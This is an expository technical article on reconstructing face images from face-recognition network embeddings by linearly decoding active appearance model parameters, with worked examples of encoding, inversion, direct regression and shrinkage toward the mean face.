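# Reconstructing face images from face-recognition networks with active appearance models

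## Face-recognition networks and the question of what they retain

Face recognition uses computers to identify the person in a photograph from the face alone. Phones use it to unlock, airports use it to check passengers against their documents, and investigators use it to search photograph archives. Modern systems rely on deep neural networks, which transform an image through a long series of simple calculations whose settings are learned from many examples. Kim, Jain and Liu (2025) describe the usual procedure in *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition*. When a person enrols, the system computes a short list of numbers from their face and stores the list, often without the photograph. Later it computes a second list from a new photograph and compares the two.

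Such a list of numbers separates people very well, but nobody can tell by looking at it whether it still holds the width of the jaw, the tilt of the head or the light in the room. One way to find out is to turn the numbers back into a picture with an active appearance model (AAM), a statistical model that describes a face by a few dozen numbers and can draw a face from them. The first step is to predict the AAM's numbers from the network's, and the second is to draw the face they describe. The picture gives an idea of what the network retained, within the limits of the prediction and the face model.

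### From a photograph to an embedding

A digital colour photograph stores three numbers for each pixel. Google's FaceNet network (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) takes a crop of the face 220 pixels square, or 145,200 numbers, and its layers reduce these to 128.

The first layer is convolutional and has 64 filters, small grids of weights that each cover a patch of 7 by 7 pixels in three colours. The layer multiplies the 147 numbers under a filter by the filter's weights, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero. The result is an activation, the number that one unit of the network outputs for a given image. The filter then moves two pixels along and the calculation repeats with the same weights, so a filter that produces a high number for an edge between dark and light does so wherever the edge is in the picture. Moving all 64 filters over the whole crop produces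 a block of 110 by 110 by 64 activations, or about 774,000 numbers, five times as many as the photograph contained.

Later convolutional layers do the same to the block of activations before them. Pooling layers between them shrink the block by keeping only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood. In FaceNet the grid shrinks from 110 positions a side to 55, 28, 14 and finally 7, so each unit near the end depends on a large part of the face and on combinations of the simpler patterns that earlier layers detected. A few fully connected layers, in which each unit takes a weighted sum over the entire previous layer, then reduce the remaining 12,544 activations to 128 numbers. The last step produces the embedding by scaling these numbers so that their squares add up to one.

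Many other networks produce an embedding indirectly. VGG-Face, as described in *Prediction error processing and sharpening of expected information across the face-processing hierarchy*, has 13 convolutional and 3 fully connected layers, the last of which produces a score for each of the 2,622 people in the training set. Because that layer is of no use for anyone else, engineers discard it after training and use the activations of the layer before it as the embedding.

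### Recognition, verification and the pull of training

Recognition asks which known person a photograph shows. Verification asks whether two photographs show the same person, whoever that may be. Dong, Sun and Hu (2019), in *Face representation by deep learning*, treat recognition as a choice among many classes and verification as a choice between two, and the practical consequences differ. To recognise a new set of people, a network generally needs further training, at least of its final classification layer. Verification needs only the distance between two embeddings and a threshold, so it works for people who never appeared in the training data. Schroff and colleagues illustrate this with photographs that vary in pose and lighting: on a scale from 0 to 4, a threshold of 1.1 sorts every pair in the illustration correctly. (Usage is not uniform. Kim and colleagues call the whole enterprise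 recognition, and use "identification" for a search through a gallery of stored faces.)

For the threshold to work, two photographs of one person must produce nearby embeddings even when the photographs look quite different, and training supplies the pressure towards this. FaceNet's training procedure draws photographs in threes: an anchor, a positive that shows the same person and a negative that shows someone else. Writing d for the distance between two embeddings, it asks that

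d(anchor, positive)² + 0.2 < d(anchor, negative)²

and it adjusts the network's weights, step by step, to reduce the amount by which the triplets violate this condition. Suppose the anchor shows a woman facing the camera in daylight and the positive shows her in half-profile under a lamp. Any part of the embedding that changes with head angle or lighting moves the two apart and makes the condition harder to meet, so training tends to weaken it. Expression is in the same position. Whatever differs reliably from one person to the next makes the condition easier to meet, and training strengthens it.

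Once the negative lies farther away than the positive by the required margin, however, the triplet contributes nothing more to training, and nothing else in the procedure removes the pose and lighting that remain. Schroff and colleagues counted this as an advantage over an earlier training objective that pulls all photographs of one person towards a single point. Later objectives are stricter. ArcFace, a widely used one, compares embeddings by the angle between them and adds an angular margin between people, which packs each person's photographs more tightly.

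Even so, the networks do not map all photographs of the same person to a single point. Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025), in *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, measured distances on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection of uncontrolled photographs. In one ArcFace network the average distance was 0.29 between photographs of the same person and 0.996 between photographs of different people. In FaceNet, which uses another measure of distance, the figures were 0.67 and 1.38. Identity cannot explain the distances between photographs of the same person, so the embeddings must also vary with something else. The researchers also found that embeddings of men and women fall into largely separate regions, although the training objective does not depend on how people are arranged as long as they are far enough apart.

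*The Good, the Better, and the Best* (2026) reports better accuracy on verification benchmarks when training explicitly forces embeddings to unlearn attributes unrelated to identity. This is further evidence that training on identity labels alone does not fully remove those attributes.

### Faces as points, and what a linear readout is

None of this information can be read directly from the embedding. No one assigned each of FaceNet's 128 numbers to a feature such as the nose or the lighting, and training gives no reason for such an arrangement to appear. The triplet condition depends only on the distances between embeddings. Rotating the whole embedding space could change all 128 numbers for every photograph but would preserve those distances, so the network would verify faces exactly as well. Kim and colleagues call these representations "highly discriminative but opaque". Interpreting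 them requires a second description of the same faces in which the numbers have a known meaning.

That description takes the form of a face space, an idea the psychologist Tim Valentine published in 1991. Valentine, Lewis and Hills (2014) review its later development in *Face-space*. Each face is a point, and the closer two points are, the more similar the faces. The population's average face is at the origin, and typical faces lie closer to it than distinctive ones. Valentine did not specify the dimensions, which could be as specific as the distance between the eyes or as global as age. Researchers later defined them using statistics computed from images. An AAM does this too, and it can also draw the face at any point.

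Drawings of face space usually show two dimensions, and Valentine and colleagues warn that such drawings can mislead. With fifty independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of one, a face typically lies about seven units from the origin (the square root of fifty). Almost no face is close to average on all fifty, so the mean face is a poor likeness of nearly everybody. In a two-dimensional drawing, it is easy to imagine many very ordinary faces around the centre.

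Two dimensions are enough to explain "linear", though. Suppose that two numbers describe a face completely: the width of the jaw and the lightness of the skin, both measured from the average, so that the mean face is (0, 0). Suppose also that a network has two units that behave as follows:

first activation = 2 × width + lightness + 5

second activation = width − lightness + 4

Each activation is a weighted sum of the face's numbers plus a constant, and that is all "linear" means here. One more unit of width always adds two to the first activation, whatever the lightness. A face with width 1 and lightness 2 produces activations of 9 and 3. Predicting activations from the face in this way is encoding. Decoding runs in the opposite direction, and in this example it is linear as well:

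width = (first + second − 9) / 3

lightness = (first − 2 × second + 3) / 3

With activations of 9 and 3 these give back 1 and 2, which is enough to draw the face.

If the network is changed so that lightness affects neither unit, faces that differ only in lightness produce identical activations, and no formula can recover the difference. If jaw width also gives no hint of lightness, the best guess for lightness is the average, zero, and the drawn face will have the right jaw and average skin. In the same way, a reconstruction would show the mean face's value for any property that the activations carried no information about.

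A linear readout can also miss information that is present. Suppose a unit's activation were the square of how much lighter or darker a face is than average. It would be 4 both for a face two units lighter and for one two units darker. No weighted sum of that activation could recover even the size of the difference, although its square root would. A linear readout that succeeds on new photographs therefore shows that the information is present in a simple form, but failure could mean either that the information is missing or that it is arranged in a more complicated way.

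Linear readout from real embeddings recovers several properties that identity training should discourage. In *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature*, Hill, Parde and colleagues (2018) rendered laser scans of 140 heads from five viewpoints under two kinds of lighting, and passed the 1,400 images through a 101-layer network trained on ordinary photographs. Linear prediction from the 512-number embedding recovered the viewpoint with an average error of 6.3 degrees, compared with 17 degrees for always answering 30 degrees, the middle viewpoint. It also identified the lighting in 95% of cases and the person's sex in 98%. The lighting test had only two conditions, but its result is hard to reconcile with the view that the network had discarded lighting. The review *The State of Modeling Face Processing in Humans with Deep Learning* notes that networks designed for identity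 recognition also encode expression.

### From reading single properties to drawing a face

Hill and colleagues read out one property at a time and had to name each one in advance. The AAM instead provides a general description of the face. Dong and colleagues used a version with 50 numbers, of which 25 encode the positions of landmarks such as the eye corners and the jaw line, and 25 encode how light or dark each part of the face is after differences in shape are removed. They computed these numbers and the network's activations for a large set of faces, then fitted a linear map from the activations to the numbers. For a new photograph, the map predicts the 50 numbers from the network's activations, and the AAM draws the corresponding face. The method requires no changes to the network, and the activations for the new photograph are the only source of information about the person in it.

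The approach comes from neuroscience. In *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, Chang and Tsao (2017) treated faces as points in a linear space of this kind. They decoded the faces shown to macaque monkeys from the responses of face cells, which are neurons in the brain areas that process faces. According to Scientific American's *How We Save Face*, 205 cells were enough. Tsao suggested in press material carried by Medical Xpress (2017) that the same approach could reveal how units in deep networks encode objects and even sentences. In 2019, Dong and colleagues applied the approach to six face-recognition networks.

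Those six were all convolutional. Vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and compute how strongly each patch should influence every other, now compete with convolutional networks. *FaceMoE* (2026), a method for recognising faces in low-resolution images, uses two of them. Kim and colleagues find no single best design, but judge that convolutional networks often still offer the better balance of accuracy and computation. Training sets have grown from 5.8 million images of 85,000 people in MS1MV2, a standard 2019 collection, to 42 million images of 2 million people in WebFace42M. Over the same years, the creators of two older collections, MS-Celeb-1M and VGGFace2, withdrew them because the people pictured had not consented. Some newer training objectives also adjust the margin to the quality of each image, so that faces too blurred to recognise affect training less. In tests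 by the US standards agency NIST that match border photographs against visa photographs, the best systems now miss the right person in 0.13% of searches through a gallery of 12.4 million.

The output has changed much less. Current networks still reduce a face to an embedding of fixed length, and linear methods still work on it. In *Unmasking Face Embeddings*, Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026) used a single linear map to convert 512-number embeddings from two convolutional networks and two transformers into the input of a general-purpose image generator. The resulting faces resembled the originals in overall appearance, but not in the fine detail that identifies a person.

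## Building the face model and drawing a face from fifty numbers

Cootes, Edwards and Taylor introduced the AAM in their 1998 paper *Active Appearance Models*, where they built a face model from 400 photographs.

### Landmarks and shape parameters

The builder first marks the same landmarks on every photograph in a collection. Cootes and Taylor (2004), in *Statistical Models of Appearance for Computer Vision*, recommend points that are easy to find on every face, such as the corners of the eyes, with equally spaced points in between to trace outlines such as the jaw. Each landmark has a horizontal and a vertical coordinate, so n landmarks give a list of 2n numbers for each face.

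Those numbers also depend on where the person stood, how far away the camera was and whether the head was tilted. To remove these differences, the builder centres every set of landmarks on the same point and picks one as a provisional average. The builder then rotates and scales the other sets to fit it as closely as possible, averages the results, and repeats the process with the new average until it stops changing. This final average is the mean shape.

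The next step is principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way of summarising many numbers that vary together. With 2n coordinates, each face is a point in a space of 2n dimensions, and the collection forms a cloud. The cloud is much longer in some directions than in others, because landmarks rarely move alone: a wide jaw shifts a dozen of them at once. PCA finds the direction in which the cloud is longest, then the longest direction at right angles to the first, and so on. (In matrix terms, these directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together, and the eigenvalues give the variance along each direction.) Every direction, or component, is a pattern of movement across all the landmarks. The builder keeps the components with the most variance and drops the rest, which gives

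x ≈ x̄ + Pb

where x is the list of coordinates, x̄ is the mean shape, the columns of P are the retained components and b holds the shape parameters. For a face with known landmarks, b = Pᵀ(x − x̄): for each component, multiply the face's deviations from the mean by the component's entries and add up the products.

A small number of components is usually enough. One of Cootes and Taylor's models used 133 landmarks, or 266 coordinates, on each of 300 faces, and 36 components accounted for 98% of the variance in those coordinates. Cootes and Taylor advise keeping each parameter within three standard deviations of zero so that the model draws only shapes like those in the collection.

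Nobody chooses what each component represents. The three strongest components in that model mainly captured turns of the head. In the model that Chang and Tsao built for their monkey experiments, the first shape component changes the hairline, face width and eye height together.

### Appearance parameters

The builder now warps each photograph so that its landmarks match the mean shape. *Diagnostically relevant facial gestalt information from ordinary photos*, which applies an AAM to photographs of patients, uses the landmarks as the corners of a mesh of triangles and stretches each triangle to fit its counterpart in the mean shape. A pixel halfway along one side of a triangle is still halfway along that side after the stretch. Chang and Tsao instead used a spline, which bends the whole image smoothly.

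After the warp, a given pixel shows the same part of the face in every image. Cootes and colleagues then adjusted each image's overall brightness and contrast to match the average, to reduce the effect of lighting. A second PCA, this time on the grey values, gives

g ≈ ḡ + Qa

where g is the list of grey values in the warped image, ḡ is their mean, Q holds the retained components and a holds the appearance parameters. Joining b and a in one list gives the face vector.

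Drawing a face reverses these steps. The appearance parameters give the grey values of a face in the mean shape, the shape parameters give the positions of the landmarks, and a warp moves the face from the mean shape to those positions.

### A model with three landmarks and four pixels

Suppose a collection has four faces, each with three landmarks and, after warping, four pixels. The landmarks are already aligned, and the vertical coordinate increases upwards.

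| Face | Left eye | Right eye | Mouth | Forehead | Left cheek | Right cheek | Chin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−32, 8) | (32, 8) | (0, −16) | 131 | 119 | 99 | 91 |
| 2 | (−31, 9) | (31, 9) | (0, −18) | 131 | 99 | 119 | 91 |
| 3 | (−29, 11) | (29, 11) | (0, −22) | 129 | 121 | 101 | 89 |
| 4 | (−28, 12) | (28, 12) | (0, −24) | 129 | 101 | 121 | 89 |

The mean shape has eyes at (−30, 10) and (30, 10) and a mouth at (0, −20). Alignment has fixed the overall size, so a face with its eyes farther apart has its mouth closer to them. One component describes all the variation: for each unit that the eyes move outwards, they also move down by one and the mouth moves up by two. The shape parameters of the four faces are 2, 1, −1 and −2. (PCA would scale the component to length one, which changes the units of the parameter and nothing else.)

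The mean grey values are 130, 110, 110 and 90, and the faces differ from them in two patterns. In the first, one cheek is 10 lighter and the other 10 darker, as if a lamp stood to one side. In the second, the forehead and chin change by 1 while both cheeks change by 1 the opposite way. The lamp pattern accounts for 200 of every 204 units of variance, or 98%, so the builder keeps it and drops the other. Face 1 deviates from the mean by 1, 9, −11 and 1. Multiplying each deviation by the matching entry of the lamp pattern (0, 1, −1, 0) and adding the products gives 20. Dividing by the pattern's squared length, 2, gives an appearance parameter of 10.

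Two numbers now specify a face. The vector (−1, 4) describes a face not in the collection, with eyes at (−29, 11) and (29, 11), a mouth at (0, −22) and grey values of 130, 114, 106 and 90. The vector (0, 0) gives the mean face. Face 1 has the vector (2, 10), and the model redraws it with its landmarks exactly right but grey values of 130, 120, 100 and 90. Each pixel is off by one because of the pattern the builder dropped.

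### What the original model adds

Because shape and appearance can vary together, Cootes and colleagues included a third analysis in the 1998 model. They joined the two sets of parameters, weighted them to make distances comparable with grey values, and ran PCA again. This reduced 23 shape parameters and 114 appearance parameters to 80 combined ones, which still explained 98% of the variation. Chang and Tsao left this step out, as did Dong and colleagues in their study of networks. Keeping the sets separate lets researchers test whether a cell or unit depends more on shape or on appearance, and it seems to lose little information for frontal faces. Ibáñez-Berganza, Lucibello and colleagues (2024), in *Information-theoretical analysis of the neural code for decoupled face representation*, found only weak correlations between shape and appearance in the photographs Chang and Tsao had used.

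The word "active" refers to a search that fits the model to a photograph without marked landmarks. The search starts from a rough guess at the parameters and the position of the face, draws the corresponding face and subtracts it from the photograph. A matrix converts the differences into a correction to the parameters, and the cycle repeats until the error stops falling. Cootes and colleagues learned the matrix by shifting the parameters of known faces, typically by half a standard deviation, and recording how the differences changed. On average, the differences explained 82% of the variance in the shifts.

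The two later studies did not need the search, because a single projection gives the parameters once the landmarks are known. Chang and Tsao placed the landmarks by hand, and Dong and colleagues used an automatic detector. Both studies therefore used the AAM only to describe and draw faces, and the accuracy of their face vectors depended on the accuracy of the landmarks.

### Two versions of the fifty numbers

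Chang and Tsao started from one frontal photograph of each of 200 people in the FEI face database. They marked 58 landmarks on each photograph, which gave 116 coordinates, and the warped images had 17,304 pixels. They kept 25 shape components and 25 appearance components. The monkeys saw 2,000 new faces instead of the originals. The researchers made these by drawing each parameter at random from a bell curve fitted to the real faces. They also removed the remaining correlations between parameters and rescaled the parameters so that shape and appearance contributed equally to the total variance. The choice of landmarks is flexible. *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties of anterior, but not middle, face-processing* used 95 to rebuild the space from the same database.

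Dong and colleagues also kept 25 components of each kind, but they used 68 landmarks, which the software toolkit Dlib placed automatically. Their photographs came from three collections. One shows people with their heads turned by up to 45 degrees to either side under ten kinds of lighting, and the other two contain uncontrolled photographs. They projected each photograph onto the components, and the AAM drew a face from the resulting 50 numbers, so they sampled no new faces.

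Each face vector in the network study belongs to a real person, unlike the 2,000 faces shown to the monkeys, so it is possible to test whether the network still recognises that person. A turn of the head moves the landmarks and changes the shading, so the shape and appearance parameters probably vary together. The 25 shape components also have to cover pose and expression, which leaves fewer for the differences between people than in a model of frontal faces.

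Dong and colleagues describe applying PCA to all the images in a collection before splitting it into training and test sets, so the test photographs probably helped determine the components. That would make test faces slightly easier for the model to draw, but it would not give a decoder any information about which face it was decoding.

### Why not use the pixels directly?

A simpler face model applies PCA to the original photographs, without marking landmarks or warping the images. Its components are called eigenfaces. Matthew Turk and Alex Pentland popularized the method in 1991.

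The weakness of eigenfaces is that adding and averaging pixels does not move anything. Suppose that, in a single row of pixels, one face has a dark eye at the third position and another has it at the fifth. Averaging the pixels gives two half-dark smudges, at the third and fifth positions. An AAM averages the positions and the darkness separately, so it draws one dark eye at the fourth. Eigenfaces can move an eye only by combining many components that remove it from one place and add it in another, and the result is blurred if some of those components are missing.

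Ibáñez-Berganza and colleagues measured the difference on 400 images from the FEI database, a neutral and a smiling portrait of each of 200 people, with 46 landmarks per image. They compared description lengths, the number of bits needed to store a set of images to a given precision, including the bits for the model itself. Separating shape from appearance requires storing the landmarks as well, so it shortens the description only if warping the images saves more bits than the landmarks add.

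At 250 by 300 pixels, the active appearance model saved more than 10,000 bits per image, out of the 600,000 that an uncompressed image of that size takes. At a width of 25 pixels, it used about 100 bits more per image, because most landmarks shift by no more than about a pixel from one face to the next and warping doesn't help. It broke even at roughly 10,000 pixels, fewer than Chang and Tsao's images contained. The estimate is conservative in one respect, since the researchers deliberately overstated how many bits the landmarks need, but it leaves out the work of finding the landmarks and warping the images.

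Warping lets PCA summarise the faces with fewer components because it makes the pixels better predictors of one another. Once the corner of the left eye is always in the same place, its grey value is a good guide to the values around it. Each pixel still varied almost as much from face to face, with a standard deviation of about 37 grey levels out of 256 that fell by only about 0.8 after warping.

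The advantage was largest for a new expression on a person already in the collection, where the landmarks change but the appearance mostly stays the same. It was smaller, but still positive, for people outside the collection. That case is more relevant to reconstruction, which usually aims to draw held-out identities.

In the same study, random eigenface combinations with 20 components produced visible artefacts, while a model that combined landmarks with warped images produced realistic faces. When the researchers redrew 20 portraits that they had left out of the model, eigenfaces blurred the edge of the face. The landmark-based model came closer to the original for every number of components except the maximum, even though the distance measure was based on eigenfaces, which automatically score a perfect zero at the maximum. But a pixel-by-pixel comparison showed no significant difference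 between the two methods. The evidence for the AAM as a drawing tool therefore comes from the pictures and from measures meant to reflect how similar faces look.

### What the model cannot draw

An AAM samples only the region that its landmarks enclose. In the network study, this region excludes hair, neck and background, so a reconstruction would lack them even if the activations encoded them in full detail.

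Dropping components removes fine detail. The 1998 model needed 114 appearance parameters to capture 98% of the variation in 400 faces, and a ready-made AAM used in *Face dissimilarity judgments are predicted by representational distance in morphable and image-computable* has 150, plus 20 for shape. With 25, a model can draw the broad pattern of light and dark but not a mole or a small scar, unless many people in the collection share it. Chang and Tsao report that faces redrawn from their 50 numbers strongly resemble the 200 originals, but they built the model from those same faces. Cootes and Taylor point out that a model can combine only the variation in its training set, so one trained on squares will not fit rectangles.

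Large turns of the head cause a different problem. Ignoring perspective, a landmark that lies a distance a to the side of the head's axis and d in front of it appears at the horizontal position

a cos θ + d sin θ

when the head turns by an angle θ. For small angles this is close to a straight line in θ, and one component can follow it. At 45 degrees it no longer is. If a linear model averages a view from 45 degrees to the left with one from 45 degrees to the right, the terms in d cancel and every a shrinks to 0.71a, so the face looks straight ahead but is 29% too narrow. Another component can correct the width, but then some combinations of the two produce shapes that no head can have. A turned head also hides part of one cheek, and no warp can restore pixels that the camera never recorded. Chang and Tsao built separate models for other views and linked them to the frontal one by regression.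 Dong and colleagues used a single model for the whole range. Models based on three-dimensional scans avoid the difficulty by turning the head before they draw it.

These limits put a ceiling on every reconstruction. The dropped components are at right angles to the retained ones, so for the landmark coordinates, and separately for the warped pixels, the errors add up simply:

squared error = squared size of what the model dropped + squared error from decoding

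In the four-pixel example, suppose a decoder estimates Face 1's appearance parameter as 7 instead of 10. The drawn grey values are then 130, 117, 103 and 90, against true values of 131, 119, 99 and 91, and the squared errors add up to 22. Of this total, 18 comes from the decoder and 4 from the model, so even a perfect decoder would leave an error of 4.

Dong and colleagues write that "there is no information loss" in going from their images to the 50 numbers. This is correct for the rendered faces, which are the images they mean. The AAM drew each rendered face from 50 numbers, so projecting it back onto the components returns the same numbers, apart from small errors in warping and rounding. The redrawn Face 1, with grey values of 130, 120, 100 and 90, gives a parameter of exactly 10 again. The original photograph also gives 10, as does any photograph that differs from it only in the dropped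 pattern. Information is lost earlier, when the AAM replaces the photograph with a rendered face, and some of the lost detail, such as moles and scars, helps to identify people.

Dong and colleagues showed their networks the rendered faces, not the photographs, so the activations could not reflect hair or skin blemishes. The researchers also compared each reconstruction with the rendered face, which the model can draw perfectly. A close match therefore means that the decoder recovered the 50 numbers well. The reconstruction's resemblance to the person in the photograph also depends on how much detail the AAM had already removed.

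## Fitting the linear map between activations and face parameters

Researchers have the 50 parameters used to render each training face and the activations that face produces in one layer of the network. They can then use linear regression to predict either the activations from the parameters or the parameters from the activations, and the choice affects how the reconstructions look.

### The encoding equation

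Dong and colleagues write encoding as

R = TP + b1ᵀ

For m units and n images, R has m rows and n columns, and each column holds the layer's activations for one image. P has 50 rows and n columns, with one face vector per column. T has m rows and 50 columns. Each entry of T is how much one unit's activation rises when one parameter rises by one and the other 49 stay fixed. The list b contains one constant per unit, and multiplying b by 1ᵀ, a row of n ones, copies those constants into every column. In the earlier example with jaw width and skin lightness, the rows of T were (2, 1) and (1, −1), and b was (5, 4).

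Real activations do not follow the equation exactly. Least squares chooses the T and b that make the sum of the squared differences between the two sides as small as possible. If P₀ and R₀ are the matrices after subtracting each row's average over the training images, the solution is

T = R₀P₀ᵀ(P₀P₀ᵀ)⁻¹

and b is the average activations minus T times the average face vector. The matrix P₀P₀ᵀ records how the parameters vary together. When they are uncorrelated, as in the faces that Chang and Tsao sampled for their monkeys, each weight is just the covariance between the unit and the parameter, divided by the parameter's variance. When they are correlated, the inverse separates the contribution of each.

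A network always produces the same activations for the same image, and 50 numbers completely determine the rendered face, so the errors of the linear fit are a non-linear function of those 50 numbers. Dong and colleagues passed each unit's prediction through a cubic curve, but it made no difference. The errors probably depend on combinations of parameters.

### Two routes from activations to a face

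One way to decode is to invert the fitted equation. Given the activations r for a new image, the estimated face vector is

p̂ = (TᵀT)⁻¹Tᵀ(r − b)

The matrix (TᵀT)⁻¹Tᵀ is the pseudo-inverse of T. The formula finds the face vector whose predicted activations come closest to the real ones.

The alternative is to regress the parameters directly on the activations:

p̂ = Dr + c, with D = P₀R₀ᵀ(R₀R₀ᵀ)⁻¹

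where c makes the average activations decode to the average face vector. Dong and colleagues describe their decoding as inverting the encoding equation. Chang and Tsao also introduced decoding as an inversion, but in practice they used direct regression, fitting it to the responses to 1,999 faces and predicting the face they had left out. (The statistical names are confusing. *A Statistical Perspective on Inverse and Inverse Regression Problems* (2017) calls inversion the "classical" estimator and direct regression the "inverse" one.)

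If the encoding equation held exactly and there were enough units, both routes would return the true face. They differ once there are errors. Take one parameter and one unit, each with mean zero and standard deviation one, and a correlation of 0.6 between them:

activation = 0.6 × parameter + 0.8 × error

The error also has a standard deviation of one and is unrelated to the parameter. Inversion divides the activation by 0.6, while direct regression multiplies it by 0.6.

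| Decoder | Average estimate for a face at 2 | Mean squared error | Correlation with the truth | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the mean | 0 | 1.00 | undefined | 0% |
| Direct regression | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.6 | 36% |
| Inversion | 2 | 1.78 | 0.6 | −78% |

Inversion is right on average for every face, but it magnifies the error so much that always guessing the mean would be more accurate. Inversion can be even less accurate when the slope is estimated from a finite sample. *A Statistical Perspective on Inverse and Inverse Regression Problems* reports an infinite expected squared error in this case, because the fitted slope in the denominator can be close to zero by chance.

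The correlation is 0.6 for both routes because correlation ignores the scale and offset of the estimates. Explained variance, which is one minus the ratio of the squared error to the parameter's variance, accounts for both. Scale matters for drawing because a decoder that doubled every parameter would correlate perfectly with the truth but draw caricatures. Chang and Tsao reported explained variance, the more demanding of the two measures, for their decoded parameters.

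The two routes also give different results when units share errors. Suppose a second unit's activation consists only of the shared error. Its encoding weight is zero, so the pseudo-inverse gives it no weight. Direct regression subtracts 0.8 times the second activation from the first, divides by 0.6, and recovers the parameter exactly. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* describes the same effect in brain recordings, where decoders give weight to sources with no relevant signal because this cancels noise. A large decoding weight is therefore poor evidence that a unit responds to a parameter, and the encoding weights in T are a better guide.

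### Why uncertain estimates move towards the mean face

Suppose the single unit above produces an activation of 2. Inversion estimates the parameter at 3.33, which fewer than one face in 2,000 would exceed, while direct regression estimates 1.2. An activation that high could come from an extreme face with little error or from a moderately unusual face with a large positive error, but moderately unusual faces are far more common. Direct regression gives an estimate closer to the average because it is fitted to a training set that reflects this difference.

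Direct regression shrinks each of the 50 parameters toward its mean, and the shrinkage is greater for parameters that the activations predict less well. If a decoded parameter correlates with the true one at 0.6, its spread across faces is 0.6 times the true spread, and faces with a true value 2 above the mean get an average estimate 0.36 × 2 = 0.72 above it. At a correlation of zero, every estimate is the mean.

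Inverting the encoding equation produces the same pull if the researcher adds an assumption about which faces are likely. *Deep adversarial neural decoding* (2017), which reconstructs faces from brain scans, fits a linear encoding model by least squares. It then assumes that each feature follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one, and averages the faces that remain plausible given the scan. If the distributions are normal and the error covariances are correct, this gives the same answer as direct regression on unlimited data.

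Shrinkage can make a reconstruction look better than it is. Schofield, Barker and colleagues (2015), in *A Model-Based Approach to Climate Reconstruction Using Tree-Ring Data*, estimated five centuries of summer temperatures in northern Sweden from the growth rings of pines. Inversion put some summers below freezing, which is not credible, while direct regression gave believable values. But the researchers warn that direct regression may hide how much the climate varied, and that inversion is more accurate for years far from the average. Similarly, *A dynamic spatial filtering approach to mitigate underestimation bias* (2022) reports that calibrating cheap air-pollution sensors by direct regression underestimates high concentrations. In face reconstruction, shrinkage changes the most distinctive faces the most, and a decoder with very little information still produces a realistic face.

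### How many units and how many images

A face vector has 50 unknowns and each unit supplies one equation, so inversion needs 50 units that are linearly independent, meaning that no unit's weights are a linear combination of the others'. With only 49 units, a face can be changed in at least one way without changing any predicted activation. When there are too few units, a general form of the pseudo-inverse picks the face closest to the mean among those that fit equally well. Direct regression still works with fewer than 50 units, as the example with one unit showed, but it predicts the average wherever the activations carry no information about the face.

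An embedding of 128 numbers has enough units in principle to recover the face parameters, but units that compute nearly the same thing are almost as unhelpful as exact copies. If one unit computes width + lightness and another computes width + 0.9 × lightness, the lightness is ten times the difference between them, so an error of 0.1 in one activation becomes an error of 1 in the decoded lightness. *Meta-learning In-Context Enables Training-Free Cross Subject Brain Decoding* (2026) gives the ideal conditions for recovering a unique image from brain activity: far more measurements than dimensions, and encoding functions without error.

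Extra units can also make direct regression overfit, because it fits one weight per unit for each parameter. Suppose a layer has 512 units whose activations have nothing to do with the faces. A regression fitted to 1,025 images would still explain, on average, half the variance of each parameter in those images, a correlation of about 0.7. With 513 images, it would explain all of the variance. The last convolutional layer in VGG-Face has 25,088 activations even after pooling, more than the 17,430 images in the largest collection that Dong and colleagues used. When activations outnumber images, the matrix R₀R₀ᵀ has no inverse, and infinitely many maps fit the training images perfectly.

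Regularisation chooses among them by penalising large weights. In ridge regression, the most common form, the map becomes

D = P₀R₀ᵀ(R₀R₀ᵀ + λI)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages the huge opposing weights that near-copies invite, at the price of pulling estimates further towards the mean face. Researchers usually choose λ by trying several values on images outside the training set. Dong and colleagues do not mention regularising their linear map.

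The final score has to come from a third set of images that were not used to fit the weights or choose λ. *Linear Modeling of Neurophysiological Responses to Speech and Other Continuous Stimuli* recommends checking predictions on new data before interpreting a model's weights. For faces, the test set should also contain new people, because a decoder fitted to twenty photographs of a woman can learn which part of the embedding space corresponds to her and return her average parameters for the twenty-first. With held-out identities, the decoder has to estimate the parameters from the facial features encoded in the embedding.

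More training images make the weights more accurate. They do not remove the errors in the activations for a new image, but combining more units can.

### How weak units can give accurate faces

Suppose 100 units each follow the earlier equation, so that every one of them correlates 0.6 with the parameter. If no other parameter varies, 0.6 is also each unit's encoding score, the correlation between its real activations and those that the linear model predicts. The simplest decoder averages the 100 activations. The parameter's contribution to the average is still 0.6, because it is the same in every unit. If the errors are independent, their average has a standard deviation of one tenth, so the correlation between the average activation and the parameter is

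0.6 / √(0.36 + 0.64 × 0.01) ≈ 0.99

Each unit alone explains 36% of the parameter's variance, and the average of all 100 explains 98%.

Errors in a network are unlikely to be independent, since units in the same layer take their inputs from the same earlier activations. If every pair of errors correlates at 0.3, the variance of the average error is (1 + 99 × 0.3) / 100, or 0.307, and the correlation becomes

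0.6 / √(0.36 + 0.64 × 0.307) ≈ 0.80

That is 65% of the variance. Adding more units of the same kind barely helps, because averaging does not remove the error they share. Even an unlimited number of units would reach only 0.81.

Decoding accuracy also depends on whether the units respond to a parameter in the same direction. Suppose the parameter raises the activation in half of them and lowers it in the other half, with the same correlation of 0.3 between errors. Subtracting one half from the other removes the shared error and keeps the parameter, so the correlation between decoded and true values returns to 0.99. Average encoding scores, such as the correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.6 that Dong and colleagues mostly found, are therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of the decoded faces. High encoding scores can be just as uninformative. If all 100 units varied perfectly with the first parameter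 and did not respond to the others, every encoding score would be 1, but the decoder could not recover the other 49 parameters.

### What a successful decoder establishes

Even if a decoder works on held-out identities, that does not show that the network uses the decoded information. *Decoding the Brain* uses the term "decoder's dictum" for the inference that if researchers can decode something from neural activity, the activity represents it. This inference relies on several assumptions, including that a linear classifier resembles the way the brain reads its own signals.

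That assumption is fairly safe for the inner layers of a network, because the next layer begins by computing weighted sums. It is weaker for the embedding, which a verification system uses only to measure distances. For example, suppose the embeddings of two people are typically 1 apart, and moving a lamp from left to right shifts an embedding by 0.01 in a direction that only lighting affects. A decoder can multiply the component in that direction by 100 and read the lighting perfectly, but the shift changes the squared distance between the two people only from 1 to 1.0001, which will almost never affect a decision.

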